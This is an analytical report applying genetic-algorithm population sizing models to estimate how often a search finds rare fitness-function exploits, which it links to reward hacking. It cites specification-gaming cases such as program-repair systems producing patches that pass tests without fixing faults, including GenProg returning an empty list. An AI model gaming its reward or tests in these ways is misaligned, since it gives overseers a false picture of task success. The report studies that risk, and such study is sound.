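# Population size and the chance of finding rare fitness exploits: what genetic-algorithm sizing models predict

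## What are population sizing models, and what makes an exploit rare?

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates those to make new candidates. A population sizing model is a formula for how many candidates the search should hold at once to find a good solution reliably. David Goldberg and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed the best-known models, mostly in the 1990s, for engineers who had been choosing the number by trial and error.

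The scores come from a fitness function, a program in which the designer tries to specify what a good solution is. A candidate that scores highly without doing what the designer wanted is an exploit (people who train language models call this reward hacking). Some exploits are so unusual that a random candidate is almost never one of them. A larger population tries more candidates in each generation, so we would expect it to find these exploits more often. Sizing models let us check this numerically, provided we define "rare" carefully.

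### One generation on eight bits

*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes the standard cycle. Each candidate is a string of L bits. The algorithm starts with random strings and computes the fitness of each. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring the fitter strings, and usually cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the tails (crossover). It also flips an occasional bit (mutation), then replaces the old population with the offspring. Each pass through this cycle is a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

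A small genetic algorithm might have a population of four strings (n = 4), each eight bits long (L = 8), and a fitness function that counts the ones. Suppose the random start gives `11010010`, `00101000`, `01110110` and `10010000`, with scores of 4, 2, 5 and 2. Selection favours the first and third strings. Swapping their bits after the third position produces `11010110` and `01110010`, which score 5 and 4. Mutation then happens to flip the third bit of `11010110`, giving `11110110` and a score of 6. Another pair of parents produces the remaining two strings, and the cycle starts again.

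In this example, crossover only moved ones between strings. The two parents had nine ones in total, and so did their children before mutation. All four starting strings end in 0, so only mutation can produce a string that ends in 1. The simplest reason population size matters is that a larger random population is less likely to lack a 1 at any given position. The probability is 1/16 for a population of four and about one in a trillion for a population of forty.

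### Exploits and intended solutions

Here the designer wants eight ones and eight ones score highest, so there is nothing to exploit. Real fitness functions are cruder measures of what the designer wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose fitness functions rewarded something they hadn't intended. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by artificial evolution, made a sorting program return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order.

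An exploit can look the same as a clever solution. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place unwelcome tricks on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that startled expert Go players, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference depends on what the designer intended. Selection acts only on scores, so a theory of how selection treats high-scoring patterns should apply unchanged to exploits.

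For example, if a bug in the counting program adds three points to any eight-bit string that begins `0110`, then `01101111` scores 9 with only six ones. The designer still wants `11111111`, which scores 8.

### Patterns, partitions and building blocks

The bug responds to the pattern `0110****`, which sixteen of the 256 possible strings fit. The literature calls such a template of fixed bits and wild cards a schema. Its order, k, is the number of positions it fixes, here four. Those four positions form a partition, a group of positions whose settings compete with one another. Lobo (2011) explains in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems* that a partition of k bits has 2^k possible settings, one of which, the building block, belongs to the best overall solution.

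"Best" in this definition means highest-scoring. In *Designing Efficient and Accurate Parallel Genetic Algorithms*, Cantú-Paz (1999) uses "building block" only for the lowest-order patterns that contribute to the global optimum. Every other setting in the same partition counts as incorrect, even one with a high average score. With the bug in place, the global optimum is `01101111`, so `0110****` is a building block and `1111****` is incorrect. If the bug had added only one point, `11111111` would have remained the optimum and the labels would be reversed. The models' "probability of success" is therefore the probability of finding an exploit only where the exploit outscores the intended solution.

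The order of an exploit is the size of the largest group of bits that must be right together before the score changes, so an exploit that takes pages to describe can still have a low order. Cantú-Paz treats two building blocks of order k on one string as two separate blocks, not as one block of order 2k. If each half of an eight-bit exploit raises the score by itself, selection can favour the halves separately and crossover can join them, and a random string contains a given half one time in 16. If the score doesn't change until all eight bits are right, they must appear together, which happens in one random string in 256.

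### Three things "narrow" can mean

People call an exploit narrow when few candidates contain it, when it is only slightly fitter than the alternatives, or when even a small change breaks it. These properties can vary independently, and population size matters differently for each.

The exploit probability, π, is the chance that one freshly generated candidate contains the exploit. For `0110****` and random strings, π is 1/16. The size of the search space is a poor guide to π, because many candidates may contain the exploit. Mitchell describes an experiment by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. He encoded each strategy in 70 bits and scored it by its average result against eight fixed opponents. With a population of only 20 and 50 generations, the algorithm often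 found strategies that scored well above Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's earlier tournaments. They did so by exploiting weaknesses of those particular opponents, which is at least close to a fitness exploit. Each run tested about 1,000 of the 2^70 possible strings. If only one string had qualified, 1,000 random draws would have found it with a probability below one in 10^17. Either a great many strings qualified or selection assembled them from parts, and probably both happened.

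An exploit can be easier to find than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the solution the designer had in mind, which suggests that π is often higher for the exploit. Rare exploits are therefore a special class and may not be typical.

*Population Sizing for Genetic Programming Based Upon Decision Making* (Sastry, O'Reilly and Goldberg, 2004) defines the margin, or signal, d, as the difference in mean fitness between candidates that carry the best pattern and candidates that carry the second best. In a random population, strings that begin `0110` have an average fitness of 7: two ones in the first half, an average of two in the second, and three bonus points. Their strongest rivals, strings that begin `1111`, average 6, so d = 1. Selection compares whole strings, so the other four bits can outweigh this difference. For example,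 `01100000` scores 5 and loses to `11110011`, which scores 6. Across all combinations of those four bits, with ties settled by a coin toss, the string with the exploit wins about 75 percent of such contests. This is the decision probability, p. Raising the bonus from three points to ten increases d to 8 and p to 1 but leaves π at 1/16.

Rarity is easily confused with fragility. Mitchell gives the probability that a pattern survives mutation as (1 − pₘ)^k, where pₘ is the chance that any one bit flips and k is the pattern's order. A pattern of order four survives 99.6 percent of the time if one bit in a thousand flips, and 66 percent of the time if one in ten does. Higher-order patterns are therefore both rarer and easier for mutation to break. But equally rare patterns can differ in how easily crossover breaks them, because that depends on the defining length, the distance between the outermost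 fixed bits. A cut can damage a pattern only if it falls between those bits. Mitchell's lower bound on survival under crossover is 1 − p_c × (defining length)/(L − 1), where p_c is the probability that crossover happens and L is the length of the string.

If the bug instead responds to the first two and last two bits, `01****10`, rather than the first four, its order and π stay the same. But its defining length rises from 3 to 7 and, if crossover always happens, Mitchell's bound falls from 57 percent to zero. The bound is pessimistic because a partner may supply the missing bits. Averaged over all seven cuts with a random partner, the chance that at least one child keeps the pattern is 79 percent for `0110****` and 47 percent for `01****10`. Two equally rare loopholes can differ this much in how long they last solely because of where their bits sit on the string.

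The sizing models include only two of these properties. π affects the supply, the number of copies of a pattern present before selection starts, and d affects p. The models leave out fragility because Cantú-Paz assumes that mutation and crossover neither create nor destroy significant numbers of building blocks. In keeping with this assumption, he ran his tests without mutation, placed the bits of each long block next to one another, and chose a type of crossover that would do those blocks little damage. The assumption is reasonable for an engineer, who can arrange the encoding to protect useful blocks. Because nobody arranges an encoding to protect a loophole, the models will tend to overstate the chance that a fragile exploit lasts.

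### Where the models came from

The theory began with John Holland, who in the early 1970s compared choosing between competing patterns to a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs. In 1975 Kenneth De Jong proposed a population size based on signal and noise, but according to Cantú-Paz, De Jong never used it in his own experiments and many people ignored it.

In 1992, Goldberg, Deb and Clark published the first practical sizing formula in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*. It accounts for what they call collateral noise, the variation in score that comes from the rest of the string, as in the contest that `01100000` lost. They describe a rough threshold for population size. Below it, the algorithm makes many wrong choices, and the result depends largely on chance or on later repairs by mutation. Above it, the algorithm reliably tells good blocks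 from bad and can solve even problems built to mislead it. The formula errs on the side of large populations, partly because it treats the choice made in the first generation as final.

Harik, Cantú-Paz and colleagues dropped that simplification in *The gambler's ruin problem, genetic algorithms, and the sizing of populations* (1997; journal version 1999). Their model tracks the number of copies of a pattern, which rises or falls by one with each contest until the pattern disappears or takes over the population. The initial supply of copies corresponds to the gambler's starting capital. Cantú-Paz later tested the model on strings of 80 to 500 bits, averaging 100 runs at each setting. Its predictions were close to the results on problems that needed from a few tens to a few thousand candidates. The fit was looser on the 500-bit strings, and he suspects that crossover had not mixed them thoroughly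 enough.

Goldberg, Sastry and Latoza studied supply separately in 2001. Goldberg (2002), in *Ensuring Building Block Supply*, adds that an adequate supply often needs a smaller population than good decisions do, so supply is seldom the limiting factor. The reverse should hold for a rare exploit with a large payoff, because it is easy to select once it appears but the first copy is hard to get.

### The question turned round

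Population sizing models estimate the smallest population that reliably finds a wanted solution. If the population is too small, building blocks are missing or selection loses them, and if it is too large, Cantú-Paz writes, the algorithm wastes time on individuals it does not need. The engineer therefore chooses a tolerable failure rate and solves for the population size, n.

Someone worried about an exploit has the opposite problem. Somebody else has already chosen n for other reasons, and the unknown is the probability that the exploit appears and takes over. The engineer's failure is now the good outcome, but a population too small for good engineering offers only limited protection. In the approximate form of the gambler's ruin model, halving a population sized for a 5 percent failure rate raises that rate only to about 22 percent, so a building block that is an exploit still wins in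 nearly four runs out of five.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly faulty objective where a poorer algorithm would not. This report uses sizing models to examine whether a larger population has the same effect. The answer will depend on conditions that Lobo lists: no mutation, binary strings of fixed length, a population of fixed size that each generation replaces completely, and a fitness function that is a sum of separate parts of equal weight. He adds that real problems rarely meet these conditions, and a bug in a fitness function has no particular reason to be one of several equal parts. A search found no published work that applies the models to exploits, so this report extends them to that case, and its arithmetic on the buggy counting program is also new.

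## How large must a random population be to contain the exploit?

In the buggy counting program, a random string has a 1 in 16 chance of beginning with `0110` and receiving the bonus. None of the four strings in the worked example did. The probability that four random strings all miss the pattern is (15/16)^4, or 77 percent. With forty strings, that probability falls to 8 percent.

The same multiplication works for any exploit. If one freshly generated candidate contains it with probability π, and the candidates are independent, then all n of them lack it with probability (1 − π)^n. At least one contains it with probability

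1 − (1 − π)^n.

The population size n that keeps the chance of a miss to α satisfies (1 − π)^n = α, so n = ln(α)/ln(1 − π). When π is small, ln(1 − π) is about −π, so n ≈ −ln(α)/π. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, a population needs about 3/π strings for a 95 percent chance of containing the exploit, and the counting program needs 47.

A random individual contains a given binary pattern of order k with probability π = 2^−k, so each extra bit doubles the population required. Going from k = 10 to k = 20 multiplies the required population by about 1,000.

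| Population size (n) | Chance of at least one copy, k = 10 | Chance of at least one copy, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 61% |

A 95 percent chance takes about 3,070 candidates for the ten-bit exploit and about 3.1 million for the twenty-bit one.

While nπ is well below 1, the chance P that the population contains the exploit is nearly proportional to n, but it grows more slowly as nπ increases. In the k = 20 column, P grows almost tenfold with each tenfold increase in population until it approaches 10 percent, then grows more slowly. Doubling a population multiplies its original P by exactly 2 − P, which is a factor of 1.9 when P is 9.3 percent and less than 1.4 when P is 62 percent.

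Lobo and Cantú-Paz both describe supply by the average number of copies, n/2^k, which doesn't show how often a population has none. A population of 1,000 holds 0.98 copies of a ten-bit pattern on average, yet 38 percent of such populations hold none and another 37 percent hold exactly one, which selection may still lose. These figures describe only the first generation because the models leave out mutation, which can supply the exploit later.

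### Exploits that come in parts

Tung and Yu (2018), in *Theoretical Perspective of Convergence Complexity of Evolutionary Algorithms Adopting Optimal Mixing*, tested the supply formula almost in isolation. Their algorithm copies a group of bits from one string to another only if the score does not fall, so the population never loses a correct group. They switched mutation off and supplied the correct grouping of bits. Success then requires only that every correct group appear somewhere in the starting population. For m groups of k bits and a population of n strings, the probability of this is (1 − (1 − 2^−k)^n)^m. On 500-bit strings with groups of five, over 10,000 repetitions, the observed success rate stayed within 1.03 percentage points of the prediction.

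Their formula also covers an exploit whose parts each raise the score. If a 20-bit exploit consists of two such 10-bit halves, a random population of 1,000 has a 39 percent chance of containing both, usually in different strings, and a population of about 3,760 has a 95 percent chance. If the score rewards only the complete set of 20 bits, a population of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the exploit, and a 95 percent chance requires 3.1 million candidates, roughly 800 times as many as when each half is rewarded.

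The expected number of copies of one particular pattern in a random population of n strings rises only in proportion to n. John Holland estimated that such a population contains on the order of n³ patterns, or schemata, and Cantú-Paz writes that this idea, called implicit parallelism, became a common explanation of why genetic algorithms work well. The estimate does not imply that a population ten times larger is a thousand times more likely to contain a given exploit, because it counts patterns of every kind, and the derivation that Cantú-Paz reproduces includes longer patterns as n grows.

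### Supplying every pattern

An engineer does not know in advance which setting of a partition is the building block, and may therefore want all of them present. Goldberg, Sastry and Latoza worked out the population this takes. As Tung and Yu restate it, the result is

n = χ^k (k ln χ + ln m),

where χ is the number of values a gene can take (two for bits) and m is the number of partitions. Liao (2019), in *Population Sizing for Selecto-Recombinative Genetic Algorithms Using Optimal Mixing*, gives the equation behind it:

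1 − 1/m = exp(−χ^k exp(−n/χ^k)).

A partition has χ^k possible patterns, and each is absent with probability close to exp(−n/χ^k). Multiplying the number of patterns by this probability gives the expected number of absent patterns, and the outer exponential is the chance that none is absent. When m is large, the equation is approximately the condition that the expected number of absent patterns equals 1/m, and solving for n gives the formula.

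This equation counts the patterns of a single partition, although Liao presents it as the condition for having every pattern of every partition with probability 1 − 1/m. For a 100-bit string with ten partitions of ten bits, the formula gives about 9,460 candidates. A random population of that size has about a 90 percent chance of containing every pattern of any one partition, but only about a 37 percent chance of containing every pattern of all ten. Repeating the derivation with all mχ^k patterns changes ln m to 2 ln m and raises the required population to about 11,800.

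Liao likens the task to the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set. An exploit is like one particular coupon, so a population needs only 2,360 candidates to contain a given ten-bit exploit at the same 10 percent failure rate. A population of 9,460 has only about a one in 10,000 chance of lacking a given ten-bit exploit, whichever ten positions it uses, and less than a 1 percent chance of containing a given twenty-bit exploit. An engineer who follows the rule therefore supplies nearly all the exploits that are as simple as the intended building blocks, and few that are much more complex.

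Genetic programming evolves programs, usually in the form of trees whose nodes are operations and values. Sastry and colleagues restate a supply formula for it that they had derived the year before:

n = (1/λ) 2^k κ (ln κ − ln ε).

Here λ is the average number of nodes in a tree, k is the number of nodes in the pattern, κ is the number of patterns that compete for the same place, and ε is the tolerated chance that one is missing. The main difference from bit strings is that a pattern of nodes has no fixed position. A tree has about λ/2^k places where the pattern could occur, compared with one in a bit string, and each place holds the wanted pattern with probability 1/κ. Substituting these two quantities into the earlier derivation, with ε in place of 1/m, reproduces their formula.

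For one particular exploit, the required population is again smaller, about −ln(α) × 2^k κ/λ. For example, a pattern of one operation with two inputs, in a language with four operations and eight possible inputs, has κ = 4 × 8 × 8 = 256. If trees average 32 nodes, about 190 trees give a 95 percent chance that at least one contains the pattern. If they average 128 nodes, 48 are enough. Population size is therefore an incomplete measure of how much the search covers, because a few long programs can have as many places for an exploit as many short ones.

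The formula assumes that every part of a tree affects its score. Sastry and colleagues warn that it underestimates the population size needed when trees carry code that does nothing, and evolved programs tend to accumulate such code. If only half the places in a tree affect its score, the search needs twice as many trees.

### Effective order

Order describes one pattern, but many patterns may trigger the same exploit. A more useful measure is the *effective order*, −log₂ π, which is the order of a single binary pattern that would be equally rare. (The sizing literature does not use this term.) If r patterns of order k trigger the exploit, and no string can contain two of them, then π = r/2^k and the effective order is k − log₂ r.

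In the counting program, if the bug responds to `0110` anywhere in the string, and not only at the start, 75 of the 256 strings trigger it. This redundancy lowers the effective order from 4 to 1.8, so nine random strings, instead of 47, give a 95 percent chance of including one that triggers the bug. A loophole that any of 1,024 separate twenty-bit patterns can trigger has an effective order of ten, and a population of 1,000 contains it with probability 62 percent instead of 0.1 percent. For wanted solutions, Tung and Yu likewise expect a problem with several global optima to need a smaller population.

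In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured this kind of redundancy in program repair. They studied two systems, SPR and Prophet, which make small changes to a faulty program and run each changed version against a set of tests. A patch that passes every test without fixing the fault is an exploit of the tests. Of 69 faults in eight open-source programs, 45 had no correct patch in the search, and no fault had more than four. There were typically hundreds to a thousand times as many wrong patches that passed the tests as correct ones.

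That ratio puts the effective order of "pass the tests somehow" about seven to ten bits below that of "fix the fault". For the programming language php, the ratio was only in the tens, or roughly three to seven bits. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has ten times as many tests as any other program's. The stronger fitness function made exploits rarer by ruling out some of the ways to produce them.

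These ratios translate only roughly into random sampling, because SPR and Prophet search in a chosen order and the counts cover only what they reached in 12 hours. The order made a large difference. At such ratios, a random search that stopped at the first passing patch would stop at a correct one less than once in a hundred attempts. But Prophet, which learns from successful human patches what to try first, placed a correct patch among its first ten passing ones for 16 faults. So π, and therefore the effective order, depends on both the exploit and the proposer. The figure 2^−k applies only when the proposer sets every bit by a fair coin flip.

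Effective order also applies to genomes that are not made of bits. Ahn and Ramakrishna extend the supply models to genomes made of real numbers in *Building-Block Supply in Real-Coded Genetic Algorithms*. A real-valued gene has no finite list of values, so "k fixed bits" has no direct meaning, but the probability π is still defined. If an exploit requires three parameters each to fall within a particular 1 percent of its range, π is one in a million and the effective order is 19.9, almost the same as in the twenty-bit case.

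### Many loopholes of unequal rarity

So far there has been one exploit with a known π. A real fitness function may have many loopholes, and nobody has a list. If loophole i has probability π_i, the expected number of different loopholes in a population of n is

Σ [1 − (1 − π_i)^n].

The sum holds even if one candidate can contain several loopholes or if some tend to occur together, because expected values add regardless.

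Suppose a fitness function has one loophole of effective order ten and 1,024 others of order twenty. On average, a population of 100 contains 0.19 of these loopholes, a population of 1,000 contains 1.6, one of 10,000 contains 10.7, and one of 100,000 contains about 94. The common loophole is almost certain to be present by 10,000, so extra candidates beyond that add almost nothing to its chance. But the chance of finding each rare one is still roughly proportional to n. The flattening in the table therefore applies to a single exploit, and the total number of exploits in the population can keep growing long after the chance of finding any particular one has leveled off.

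How fast the number of loopholes found grows depends on how the π_i are spread out, which has to be measured. The closest evidence comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to expose faults. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 paper that models the discovery of software vulnerabilities, describes a discovery rate that falls as a power law when a fuzzer mutates inputs without looking inside the program. Because a power law has a long tail, some vulnerabilities turn up only after a very long search. For example, if the rate of new finds fell as 1/√n, the total would grow as √n, and a hundred times as many candidates would find ten times as many loopholes. This growth would level off only when few loopholes were left to find.

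*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses mathematics from ecology for this problem. An ecologist catching insects in a rain forest soon finds the common species but misses many rare ones, and has to estimate how many remain. Böhme treats each generated input as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. The central hypothesis is that we can learn about the species still missing from the rare ones already found.

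The formula above shows why that is plausible. The expected number of new loopholes in the next candidate is Σ π_i(1 − π_i)^n. The expected number seen exactly once in n candidates is Σ nπ_i(1 − π_i)^(n−1), which is almost exactly n times as large. Someone who has scored 10,000 candidates and seen five loopholes once each can therefore expect about one new loophole in the next 2,000, without knowing any of the π_i. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives a formula for extrapolating further ahead, also based on the number of species seen once.

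Böhme tested such estimators on six security-critical programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that they had reasonably low bias and high precision. This is encouraging for genetic algorithms because the fuzzer, AFL, did not sample independently. It favoured variations on inputs that had already been interesting, much as selection does.

### When no exploit has turned up

Estimation is hardest when the sample contains no exploits. If each candidate has probability π of containing an exploit, then n independent candidates all lack one with probability (1 − π)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives π ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If π were larger than 3/n, a sample with no exploits would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound on π with 95 percent confidence.

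A clean sample of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.003, or an effective order of 8.4. It cannot rule out the ten-bit exploit, which is absent from 38 percent of such samples, and it provides almost no evidence about the twenty-bit one. Much larger samples lower the bound considerably. When Böhme wrote, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion per project. If one project's inputs were independent and all clean, a day of them would exclude any total π above 1.5 in 100 billion, an effective order of about 36.

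Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's objection that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can conclude with any confidence that none exists. The rule of three is consistent with this, because it only puts an upper bound on how often exploits occur among the proposer's candidates, and an exploit with a tiny π can always remain. The bound also assumes that somebody would recognise the exploit on seeing it, but exploits can pass for clever solutions. It assumes independent candidates too, so a proposer that keeps producing near-copies of one idea gives less assurance than its sample size suggests.

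Even with those conditions met, a clean pilot run is weak evidence that a larger run will be clean. Suppose a designer inspects 1,000 random candidates, finds no exploit, and then starts the real search with another 1,000. If π equals the upper bound of 0.003, the new population contains an exploit with probability 95 percent. To reduce that worst-case probability to 5 percent, the designer would first have to inspect about 58,000 candidates without finding an exploit. A starting population ten times larger would need a pilot ten times larger.

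## Once one copy exists, does selection keep it?

A random population of 1,000 has a 62 percent chance of containing a given ten-bit exploit. Most populations that contain it have only one copy. Selection can lose that copy immediately, because a good pattern may be on a string whose other bits score badly. The sizing models include this risk through the decision probability, p, which is the chance that a string with the pattern beats a string with its strongest rival.

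### How the other bits hide an advantage

In the buggy counting program, strings that begin `0110` lose about a quarter of their contests with strings that begin `1111`, despite a one-point margin. Goldberg and colleagues worked out in general how often this collateral noise reverses the result. They took the fitness function to be a sum of m separate parts, one for each partition. A string's score is then a sum of many random contributions, so it roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and so does the difference between two scores. The decision probability is

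p = Φ(d / (σ√(2(m − 1)))).

Here d is the margin between the pattern and its strongest rival, σ is the standard deviation of one partition's contribution to the score, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula uses m − 1 because the partition being compared adds no noise, and it includes a factor of 2 because both strings are noisy.

In the counting program, the noise comes from four single bits, each with σ = 0.5, so a one-point margin wins a contest with probability p = Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent, close to the exact 75 percent. With 100 such bits, the same margin would win only 56 percent of contests, but a margin of 8 points would still win 87 percent and a margin of 20 points 99.8 percent.

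The 1992 model converts p to a population size by assuming that if selection favours a pattern in the first generation, that pattern will take over. The required population is then proportional to (m − 1)σ²/d², so halving the margin d quadruples the population needed.

### A random walk in the number of copies

In the gambler's ruin model of Harik and colleagues, the algorithm can recover from mistakes. The model tracks x, the number of copies of one partition's building block, which starts at about n/2^k in a random population. Selection is a series of contests, each between a string with the block and a string with its strongest rival. The winner replaces the loser, so x rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p. The process stops at x = 0, where the block is gone and nothing can bring it back, or at x = n, where every string has it. This is the classic problem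 of a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he loses everything or wins all his opponent's money.

Let f(x) be the chance of eventual takeover from x copies. One contest later the count is x + 1 or x − 1, so f(x) = p f(x + 1) + (1 − p) f(x − 1). Rearranging this gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = r [f(x) − f(x − 1)], where r = (1 − p)/p.

Each extra copy therefore adds r times as much to the chance of takeover as the copy before it did. Since f(0) = 0 and f(n) = 1, adding up these shrinking steps gives f(x) = (1 − r^x)/(1 − r^n), and from the usual starting point

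P(success) = (1 − r^(n/2^k)) / (1 − r^n).

A larger population makes a block with even a small advantage more likely to take over. Lobo gives the example of a block that wins 51 percent of its contests and starts in half the population. Its chance of taking over is about 55 percent with 10 strings and above 99.99 percent with 1,000. If the block has no advantage (p = 0.5), the formula reduces to its starting share, 1/2^k, whatever the population size.

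When r^n is negligible, setting the chance of failure to α and solving for n gives n = 2^k ln(α)/ln(r). For small margins this is approximately

n = −2^(k−1) ln(α) σ √(3.14(m − 1)) / d,

where 3.14 stands for the circle constant, since π already denotes the exploit probability. Each extra bit in the block doubles the population, as in the supply formula. But halving the margin now only doubles the population, and it grows with the square root of the number of partitions. For strings made of twenty four-bit blocks with d = 1 and σ = 1.1, a 5 percent failure rate takes about 2,000 candidates by the 1992 formula and about 204 by the newer one.

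### How closely the model fitted

Cantú-Paz reports the tests in a chapter based largely on the paper by Harik and colleagues. The most relevant ones used deceptive traps. In a four-bit trap, the score rises with the number of zeros, except that four ones score highest, one point above four zeros. Improving the score step by step therefore leads away from the best pattern, so all four ones have to appear together. Selection would act in much the same way on an exploit that raises the score only when complete and whose bits are otherwise rewarded for other values.

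The predicted share of correct blocks was close to the observed share on strings of twenty four-bit traps, with populations of up to 300. It was also close on strings of ten eight-bit traps, where the formula calls for about 3,000 candidates to keep the failure rate at 5 percent. The 1992 model predicted far too low a share on both problems, especially in small populations, where the result depended mainly on whether the initial population contained the correct block.

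Other tests varied one condition at a time on a 100-bit version of the counting problem, without the bug. When every tenth bit counted for only 0.8 or 0.6 of a point, those lighter bits ended up correct more often than predicted. Cantú-Paz suggests that the heavier bits settle first, which removes much of the noise before the lighter ones settle. Adding random error to the scores had roughly the predicted effect. His formulas put the population needed to get 95 percent of the bits right at about 26 with no added error, 37 when the error's variance equals the natural variance in scores, and 46 when it is twice that.

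Harsher selection, in which each winner has to beat three or seven others instead of one, also raises the required population, from 26 to about 40 and then 62. This is because a string with the better bit is more likely to meet a rival with a lucky background. Cantú-Paz models this by subtracting a fixed amount from the margin, 1.15σ for groups of eight. On this problem, that removes more than half of a one-point margin but only about 6 percent of a ten-point one. Harsh selection should therefore eliminate a larger share of small, legitimate improvements than of blatant exploits.

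The original argument for the random walk was an analogy. Rudolph, in *Analysis of a Non-Generational Mutationless Evolutionary Algorithm for Separable Fitness Functions*, gave it a firmer basis for an algorithm that builds each child by drawing every gene separately from the whole population. This mixing breaks any link between a gene and its neighbours. The resulting formula consistently overestimates the population needed. Rudolph could only conjecture why the model also fits ordinary generational algorithms so well.

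### When the expected number of copies is below one

In all of Cantú-Paz's tests, p was below 0.57. An exploit with a large payoff has a p far above that range, where the starting point of the walk becomes a problem. The formula starts from the expected number of copies, which can be a fraction, but a real population has either no copies or at least one. For a ten-bit pattern with p = 0.99 in a population of 1,000, the formula gives a 99 percent chance of takeover, although 38 percent of such populations contain no copy. For a twenty-bit pattern it gives 0.44 percent, more than four times the chance that the pattern is present. As p approaches 1, the predicted chance of success approaches 100 percent however rare the exploit is.

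Rudolph rounds the starting number of copies down to a whole number, so the predicted chance of success for the ten-bit pattern is zero in any population below 1,024 and 99 percent at 1,024.

A better correction lets the starting number vary. The sizing literature does not appear to contain it, but it takes only a few lines. If each of n candidates independently contains the exploit with probability π, the number of copies, X, follows a binomial distribution. Given X copies, the chance of takeover is (1 − r^X)/(1 − r^n), so only the average value of r^X is missing. Each candidate multiplies r^X by r with probability π and by 1 otherwise, so its average factor is 1 − π + πr, and n candidates give (1 − π(1 − r))^n. Therefore

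P(success) = [1 − (1 − π(1 − r))^n] / (1 − r^n).

This is the supply formula with π(1 − r) in place of π, except for the denominator, which is close to 1 in a large population unless p is very near one half. The factor 1 − r is the chance that a single copy takes over a large population. The table applies both formulas to a ten-bit exploit.

| Decision probability (p) | Chance that one copy takes over (1 − r) | Success at n = 1,000, original formula | Success at n = 1,000, corrected formula | Population for 95% success, corrected formula |
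|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 78,000 |
| 0.60 | 33% | 33% | 28% | 9,200 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 66% | 48% | 4,600 |
| 0.90 | 89% | 88% | 58% | 3,450 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 62% | 3,100 |

The two formulas agree for weak patterns but differ for strong ones, so tests with p below 0.57 could not have exposed the problem. At p = 0.99, making the exploit win every contest would add less than half a percentage point to the 62 percent, while doubling the population would raise it to about 86 percent. For an exploit with a huge score advantage, the main limit is therefore whether the population contains a copy at all. At p = 0.51, a single copy nearly always dies out, and doubling the exploit's small edge helps about as much as doubling the population.

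When nπ is small, the chance of success is close to nπ(1 − r). Selection therefore lowers the curve for a rare exploit without changing its shape, and making the population ten times larger still makes success nearly ten times as likely.

### Weaker rivals and unequal scores

Cantú-Paz and Goldberg list the random-walk model's simplifications in *On the Scalability of Parallel Genetic Algorithms*. The pattern always competes against its strongest rival, p stays constant throughout the run, and patterns come only from the random initial population.

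Assuming that a new exploit always competes against the strongest rival understates its chance of surviving. In the first generation, most opponents carry some ordinary pattern. In the counting program, a string with the exploit beats a randomly chosen string without it 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent against the strongest rival. The strongest rival becomes the usual opponent only after a few generations of selection, and by then a lucky exploit has many copies.

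p also changes during the run. Lobo points out that the noise shrinks as the rest of the population converges. In the extreme case, all other positions are identical and the better pattern always wins. A rare exploit present at the start benefits little from this, because its single copy has to survive the noisiest contests first. One that mutation produces late in the run, in a nearly uniform population, could win with only a tiny fitness advantage.

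The formula for p also assumes that the score is a sum of parts with similar weight. Many bugs don't fit this assumption. GenProg's sorting program passed its tests by returning an empty list, and it would have passed whatever other code it contained. When an exploit overrides the rest of the score in this way, the other genes can't change the score, and p is close to 1. p is also high when an exploit simply adds far more to the score than any other part. In both cases, success depends more on supply, meaning whether the population contains a copy of the exploit at all.

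### Copies that break

Crossover and mutation can destroy copies of the exploit. A rough calculation, again not from the sizing papers, shows how much of this loss the exploit can survive. In the pairwise selection that Cantú-Paz used, every candidate enters two contests per generation and gets one place among the parents for each win, so an exploit that always wins gets two places. If each copy has a probability s of surviving crossover and mutation intact, the exploit leaves 2s copies on average. When s is below one half, the number of copies tends to shrink each generation, even if the exploit wins every contest.

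Suppose mutation flips each bit with probability pₘ, so a ten-bit pattern survives with probability s = (1 − pₘ)^10. While an exploit that always wins is still rare, each copy leaves an average of 1.8 intact copies in the next generation at a mutation rate of 1 percent and 1.2 at 5 percent. At 10 percent it leaves only 0.7, so the exploit disappears. Even at the two lower rates, the exploit never quite takes over. Once it is common, its copies compete with one another while mutation keeps breaking them, and its share of the population settles at 2 − 1/s, which is 89 percent at the 1 percent mutation rate and 33 percent at the 5 percent rate.

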